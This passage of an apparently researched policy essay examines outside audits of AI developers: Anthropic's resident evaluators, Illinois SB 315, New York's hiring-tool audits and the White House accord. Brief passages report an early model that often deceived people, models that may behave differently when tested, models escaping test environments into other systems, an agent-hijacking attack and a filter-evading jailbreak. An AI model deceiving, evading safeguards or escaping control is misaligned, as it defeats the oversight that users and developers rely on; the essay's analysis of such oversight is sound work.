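Meeting the threshold also does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff or models, and do more research on security and alignment. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Gujarat's regulator could act on an accurate report by cutting off a factory's electricity, but METR's report carries no comparable penalty. Anthropic also writes the threshold itself and can change it, as it did between its previous risk report and the August *Risk Report*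 (2026).

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers should slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Because a promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, considers this Amodei's most important admission.

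Six days after the essay was published, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. Evaluators with this kind of access can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the people who make them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for this work.

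*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays its outside evaluator, Accenture, although Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but so was Arthur Andersen, and its partners still kept Enron as a client for the fees. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it could lose business if its evaluators found that a leading model was unsafe to use.

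METR's position is stronger on both counts. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic added that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their reports. METR's review of the misalignment report came out five days after the announcement, but Anthropic could have blocked it because the reviewers had agreed to that work under older terms.

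*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) presents two critics' objections to the plan. One is Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He calls Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He thinks auditors need to talk to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also wants every role on the development team to have a counterpart on the audit team, because nobody can properly audit work they don't know how to do.

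His second objection, which is in tension with the first, is that evaluators who get a badge and a desk, and have drinks with the staff on Fridays, will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Factory audits give this worry a little support, since auditors reported slightly fewer violations when someone on the team had been to the factory before. But METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and still published a finding that the company's public report had understated the acceleration. That is a good sign, though staying independent will be harder after two or three years. Evaluators could serve for a fixed term and then hand over to colleagues who had never worked there, though the new evaluators would lack some of what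 their predecessors had learned.

The critics' third objection is to redaction. Amodei would let Anthropic remove information that is sensitive for security, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves such a right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial rather than technical.

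The November assessment was an early test of these limits. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions, including one that was unwelcome to Anthropic, so the rule against hiding unfavourable findings was apparently followed. But "proprietary" is a broad category. Anthropic withheld most of the best evidence, and an outsider can't tell whether it removed only what would have helped competitors. A second team with the same access, like the one Brundage and colleagues propose for repeating audits, could judge whether the redactions were necessary. Mowshowitz favours the blunter method of having Congress subpoena the full report.

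In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written for Tech Policy Press, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to the whole approach. He asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was ahead in the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Amodei's motives matter to whether the arrangement lasts, though not to whether resident evaluators would work, because a company that volunteers to admit evaluators can also ask them to leave. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, which could remove that choice.

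Even well-placed evaluators may draw the wrong conclusions from tests, since models may behave differently when they recognise a tester.

### Faults that developers fixed

Advocates claim that outside assessments change what companies do, and some cases are documented. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick to hijack the AI could have taken over the agent's computer and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

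The American and British institutes also attacked the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with dangerous requests. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic describes a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past safeguards on many different requests. The testers had disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards rather than only blocking that method.

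Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people so often. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card (2025), the technical document that accompanies a release. It attributed the behaviour largely to a training problem, which it corrected before launch. Anthropic's own staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions, so the company might have made the correction without Apollo.

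The three cases show that outsiders find important faults before or soon after release. But in each case the developer is the main source for how well it responded, and developers have little reason to publicise warnings they ignored. Such cases therefore can't establish what share of assessors' findings lead to a repair.

These fixes are weaker evidence about culture. Like BP's refinery at Whiting, a software company can fix a flaw within days and keep the habits that produced it. Anthropic's redesign of its safeguards went further than a quick repair because it dealt with a class of attacks, but it still concerned a product, not how staff treat one another's objections.

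### Resignations and a public warning

Some of the most visible evidence about safety culture comes from people who left. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, responded that he personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but that he thought current models posed little risk. His public response suggests that at least senior staff at Anthropic have some freedom to speak.

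David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Robinson's criticism is especially relevant because in his job he saw how the company turned its test results into public statements. But one resignation can't show how many colleagues agree with him. People who are content rarely resign in public, and people who are afraid may stay and keep quiet, so a company with no public resignations could have a worse culture than one with several. An anonymous survey, like the Baker panel's at BP, would be a better guide to what employees think.

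We also can't learn much about the effect of outside assessment from either resignation. Coxon left the same month Anthropic announced its plan for resident evaluators, before they could have changed anything.

On 18 November a public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promises to pause development on its own if necessary. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

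The statement is evidence about trust only among the people who chose to sign it. It appeared two weeks after METR's report and a month after Anthropic gave METR's team access, so greater openness had evidently not gained these critics' trust. They may have been right to withhold it. They object to what Anthropic is building and how fast, and an assessor who confirms that the company is accelerating gives them more reason to worry.

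### What a staff survey would need to show

During its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR looked at employee surveys as evidence of how much AI was speeding up research. The risk report that METR criticised in May drew on a survey with a similar purpose. Neither use shows outsiders whether Anthropic's engineers feel able to delay a launch, or whether they feel more able to since evaluators arrived. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of safety culture at any frontier AI company, and METR's later reviews covered the risks from models and the speed of research.

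Measuring a change in culture would require asking staff the same questions before the evaluators arrived and at intervals afterwards. METR's objections to Anthropic's earlier survey would also apply, so the sample should be large, the wording neutral and the answer options detailed enough to show small changes. An outside organisation should collect the answers anonymously and report them separately for safety staff, other engineers and managers. It should repeat the survey for several years, because an early improvement can fade, as it seemed to in the Hong Kong hospital.

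METR's staff began work at Anthropic in August 2026, so only a survey from before then could serve as a baseline there. Developers that have not yet admitted resident evaluators could still collect a baseline.

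## Audit duties for AI in New York City, Illinois and the White House accord

METR's team works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. An audit duty would remove that choice. New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest frontier AI developers from January 2028. In September 2026, six companies promised President Donald Trump that they would bring in outside auditors, though no law requires them to keep that promise.

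| | New York City, Local Law 144 | Illinois, SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Employers that rely heavily on automated tools to hire or promote | Frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | The six companies that signed |
| Against what standard | A formula that compares selection rates by sex and race, with no pass mark | The law's own requirements and the developer's safety framework | Whether the company's controls work as the company intended |
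| Who may audit | Anyone with no role or financial interest in the tool or the company | A firm with relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer | An "independent external auditor or evaluator", with no definition |
| Who pays | The employer or the tool's vendor | The developer | Not stated |
| What the company must publish | A summary of the results | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing |
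| What follows a bad result | Nothing under this law | Possible fines if the developer broke its own framework | The company fixes the problem, and a board committee oversees the repair |

### Bias audits in New York City

Local Law 144 applies to software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for jobs or promotions. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

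The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most successful group to get an "impact ratio". Suppose a tool selects 100 of 400 men and 60 of 300 women for interview. It has selected 25% of the men and 20% of the women, so the impact ratio for women is

20% / 25% = 0.80

Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could post that figure and keep using the tool. The employer might still lose a lawsuit under other discrimination laws. Auditors don't have to check for bias by age or disability, or test whether the tool picks people who do the job well.

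*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to examine the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out data from certain periods, as long as the summary discloses this. A reader would then know that data was missing but not whether it would have changed the ratio.

People who sell audits have made some of the same complaints. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) draw on audits that employers commissioned under the law to identify limits in the law's data requirements, coverage of demographic groups and measures of bias. Both work for Eticas, an audit firm that built software to help employers comply, so they know the law well but would also gain from a broader one.

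### What 18 posted audits can show

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for audits and notices to candidates. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The missing audits don't necessarily mean that many employers are breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways, and they don't have to tell anyone if they decide they don't. An employer with no posted audit may have no such tool, may think its tool is exempt, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation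 applies.

The rate of compliance depends on a number nobody has. Suppose the law covered all 18 employers that posted an audit. If it covered only 10% of the 391 in total, then 18 out of about 39 complied:

18 / 39 ≈ 46%

If it covered half of them, the rate drops to about 9%.

Employers with bad results have the most reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. An employer could commission an audit, see a low impact ratio, give managers slightly more say over hiring and post nothing. The published audits would then make hiring tools in general look fairer than they are.

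The city did little to find out which employers were breaking the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two in two years. The low number is weak evidence of compliance, since candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool that nobody has told them about. The department also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

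So at least some of the silence was probably noncompliance. The Comptroller rechecked the department's work, much as repeat measurements in Gujarat rechecked the work of pollution auditors, and found a similar gap.

The law gives auditors data that job applicants can't see, and it makes results public when employers accept that it covers them. But it doesn't ensure that the public hears about the worst tools, which well-placed trust would require. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) judges that the law was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An audit that consists of ratios also can't show whether a recruiter who suspected bias would feel able to say so.

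### Yearly audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but Illinois is the only state that requires an independent audit, according to a summary by the law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

Developers will find it harder to argue that this law doesn't apply to them. It covers any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Outsiders can only estimate how much computing a model took, but revenue is easier to check than how much a manager relies on a hiring tool.

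The Act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers harm that a model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. An auditor therefore needn't look at emotional dependence on chatbots, which Brundage and colleagues would include in audits.

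From 2028 each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased model weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The Act doesn't set the level of risk at which a developer must stop. The yearly audit checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including whether it has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. But a developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can't significantly lower its standards without telling the public.

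The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, as auditors do for company accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. This includes checking whether the developer has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them enough power to do so. This is the closest any of the three schemes comes to auditing safety culture. An auditor could learn a lot by asking when one of these people last delayed a launch. But the Illinois Act gives auditors a right to "materials" and doesn't mention interviews, and documents may show who has formal authority without showing whether colleagues listen to them.

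Its protections for employees may do more for safety culture than the audit. A developer must not punish staff who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the state or to a manager. It must also give them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors don't see reports that accuse them of wrongdoing. Such a channel will work only if staff trust it, and Boeing's employees doubted that their company's Speak Up portal was anonymous.

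### Independence, secrecy and fines in Illinois

Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act doesn't define "financial interest" or expressly ban consulting, so on a narrow reading, Arthur Andersen could have met these conditions while it sold consulting to Enron. The Act also doesn't limit how long a developer may keep the same auditor.

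Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI has no such standards yet, so for now the auditor will largely decide what the phrase means. The Act does not create a body to inspect the auditors' work, like the PCAOB in finance, or require a second team to repeat any of it.

Auditors should see much more than the public does. They have a right to everything they reasonably need, including the unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require them to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes, which could make it hard to write a well-documented report.

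Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The report must cover the auditors' methods, their conflicts of interest and any significant failures to comply. These rules require far more disclosure than the "minimalist" acknowledgment that Homewood and colleagues warn about. However, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency have an express right only to the redacted report, so they may be unable to judge whether the redactions were justified.

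A developer is not automatically penalized for a bad audit. But the attorney general can take it to court for violating its own framework, and an honest audit report would be useful evidence. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level costs $1 million or more, so a developer could pay less for skipping its first audit than for having a thorough one. Bad publicity would probably deter developers more than the fine. The Act gives the state no power to stop a model's release.

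After Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns, legislators made late amendments to the Illinois bill that clarified the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. They also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. The extra year could be useful, because few firms can do these audits yet.

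If the Act works as written, auditors will see what outsiders can't, and the public will be able to read their findings. The Act does less to ensure that auditors report honestly, since the companies they audit will still choose them. It also doesn't ensure that a company that passes is safe. On safety culture, it requires regular audits and requires employees' warnings to reach the directors, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to give the directors the audit report.

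### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the accord's emphasis on hacking to recent incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got out of their test environments and, in some cases, into other organisations' systems.

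The two-page accord sets out "four layers of controls and audits". Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator is then to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). Finally, an independent board committee is to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

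A control can operate as intended and still be too weak. If a company intends its filter to block 90% of requests for help with a biological weapon, and the filter does so, the auditor can report that it works as intended. The accord lets the company decide whether 90% is enough.

The board committee is the accord's best feature for safety culture, because auditors can report to it without going through the managers they criticise. But a monitor also reported to BP's directors, and serious hazards remained at Texas City.

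The accord does little for public trust by comparison. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But the companies did not promise to publish their auditors' findings, even though publishing the findings raised voters' confidence most in the election audit experiments.

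The accord originally had no deadlines, but the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on some on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The December statement names SpaceX instead of xAI, which was named in the September accord. Both are Elon Musk's companies.

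The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies have set no date for an auditor to finish an audit. A company could even hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards that the auditor is supposed to check. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited audit takes weeks to a few months, so directors who meet in January will probably have to judge compliance without an audit report.

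### Objections to the accord

Nobody can enforce the accord. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, responded that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump seemed unsure that outsiders could police the companies. He told reporters that it was very hard for somebody to "get into these models" because they are so complex.

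Another objection is that almost anyone could be the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define a qualified auditor or independence and has no rule on conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A company could even hire the firm that designed its controls to audit those controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain customers if the government required accreditation. Her argument is still sound, and Anthropic's arrangements illustrate it. In the announcement that mentioned signing the accord, Anthropic named METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but the accord's wording treats them alike.

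The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people signed eleven days before the accord, sets out a stricter definition. It calls on developers to use evaluators that they don't own or govern, that do no other significant business with them and that have full control over what they write. It also calls on developers to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose where they disagree. The accord contains none of these conditions. SB 315, like the letter, forbids payment that depends on the findings, but it doesn't clearly rule out other business and requires only one auditor.

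Costly audits could also help the largest companies. Desai warns that small developers may not be able to afford a demanding assurance process. An audit at Brundage and colleagues' lowest level costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, which is about 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year but 3% to 6% for one that earns $10 million. Illinois exempts small developers, and the accord binds only its signatories. But small developers could lose business later if customers began to avoid any developer without an audit, as participants in the label experiments gave a lower rating to a system without a label. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they might choose standards that suit companies of their own size.

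The Center for Democracy and Technology, which sets out eight conditions for effective outside assessment, warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. New York's experience fits the first two warnings, because auditors calculate ratios for a few groups while many tools escape the law. The accord is more exposed to the third, because its signatories can tell the public they have hired auditors without having to show what the auditors found.

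### The case for starting with a pledge

A voluntary promise has some advantages over a law, including speed. The accord's signatories are due to hire auditors about three months after they signed, whereas developers in Illinois have almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audit year. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and Congress is deadlocked, according to Duball, so without the accord there may have been no federal commitment at all. Because the six companies made the same promises together, none of them has to bear the cost while its rivals do nothing.

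It may also be too early to write detailed rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. New York wrote a formula into its rules and now has audits that precisely measure something narrow. A year or two of voluntary audits might show which methods find real faults before a legislature makes any of them compulsory. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start", and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

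This argument works only if outsiders can learn from the voluntary audits, but the companies can keep them secret. Earlier industry schemes also had stronger enforcement. American nuclear operators that ignored INPO knew that a government regulator could close their plants, and clothing brands that broke the Bangladesh Accord could face arbitration. A promise with no such threat could even delay a law, since politicians who oppose the law can cite the promise as a substitute. The companies could answer much of this criticism by publishing their auditors' names, contracts and reports.

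### Who counts as an auditor

Other states are trying to settle who may audit AI. California has passed two laws on this, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for outside verifiers of AI. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Most of the accord's signatories have their headquarters in California, so these rules could supply the definition that the accord lacks. Virginia took a more cautious step with HB 797, which orders a study of how the state might license auditors. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on several of them.

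A register would bring some order to a field that the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes as fragmented and mostly ad hoc. But Gujarat's pollution auditors were also officially certified, and many still made up readings. California would need to check auditors' work so that it could remove dishonest ones from its register.

Accountants have started to sell AI assurance without waiting for these laws. Desai describes a combined service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents. An accountant carries out a SOC 2 examination, a widely used check of how well a company's controls protect its customers' data. The company can also seek AIUC-1 certification, which requires its AI agents to be tested every quarter. The Karachi factory fire showed that a certificate can go out of date within weeks, a problem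 that frequent retesting addresses.

The service is a promising way to combine the skills of accountants, who know how to examine controls, and the technical testers, who know how AI agents fail. An insurer also has a reason to be strict that an ordinary auditor lacks, because it loses money if a product it certifies later causes expensive harm. But the certificate is for AI agents, mostly ones that businesses buy. It doesn't cover whether a frontier developer would notice that its next model could help build a weapon, or whether its managers would then delay the release. A customer who sees the accountants' name on a certificate could easily assume that it covers these questions too.

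None of these measures changes who pays the auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. Under the Illinois Act, large developers will pay the state fees to cover the cost of running it. Legislators could add the cost of the audits to those fees and let the state choose and pay the auditors, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

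### Federal proposals

Congress may eventually replace some of these arrangements. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft dated 2 June, has a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Illinois lets developers declare that they will follow federal rules on audits and incident reporting instead of the state's if the federal rules become at least as strict. The White House accord is very unlikely to qualify because it doesn't require anything.

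OpenAI has also published a blueprint for a federal law that includes third-party audits. A reviewer in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists audits and other major requirements without mentioning the earlier steps they depend on. The accord's timetable has the same problem, because auditors are due in December but the standards for them to check are due in January. Illinois can avoid this problem if someone writes standards for auditing frontier AI by January 2028, before the first auditors have to follow them.
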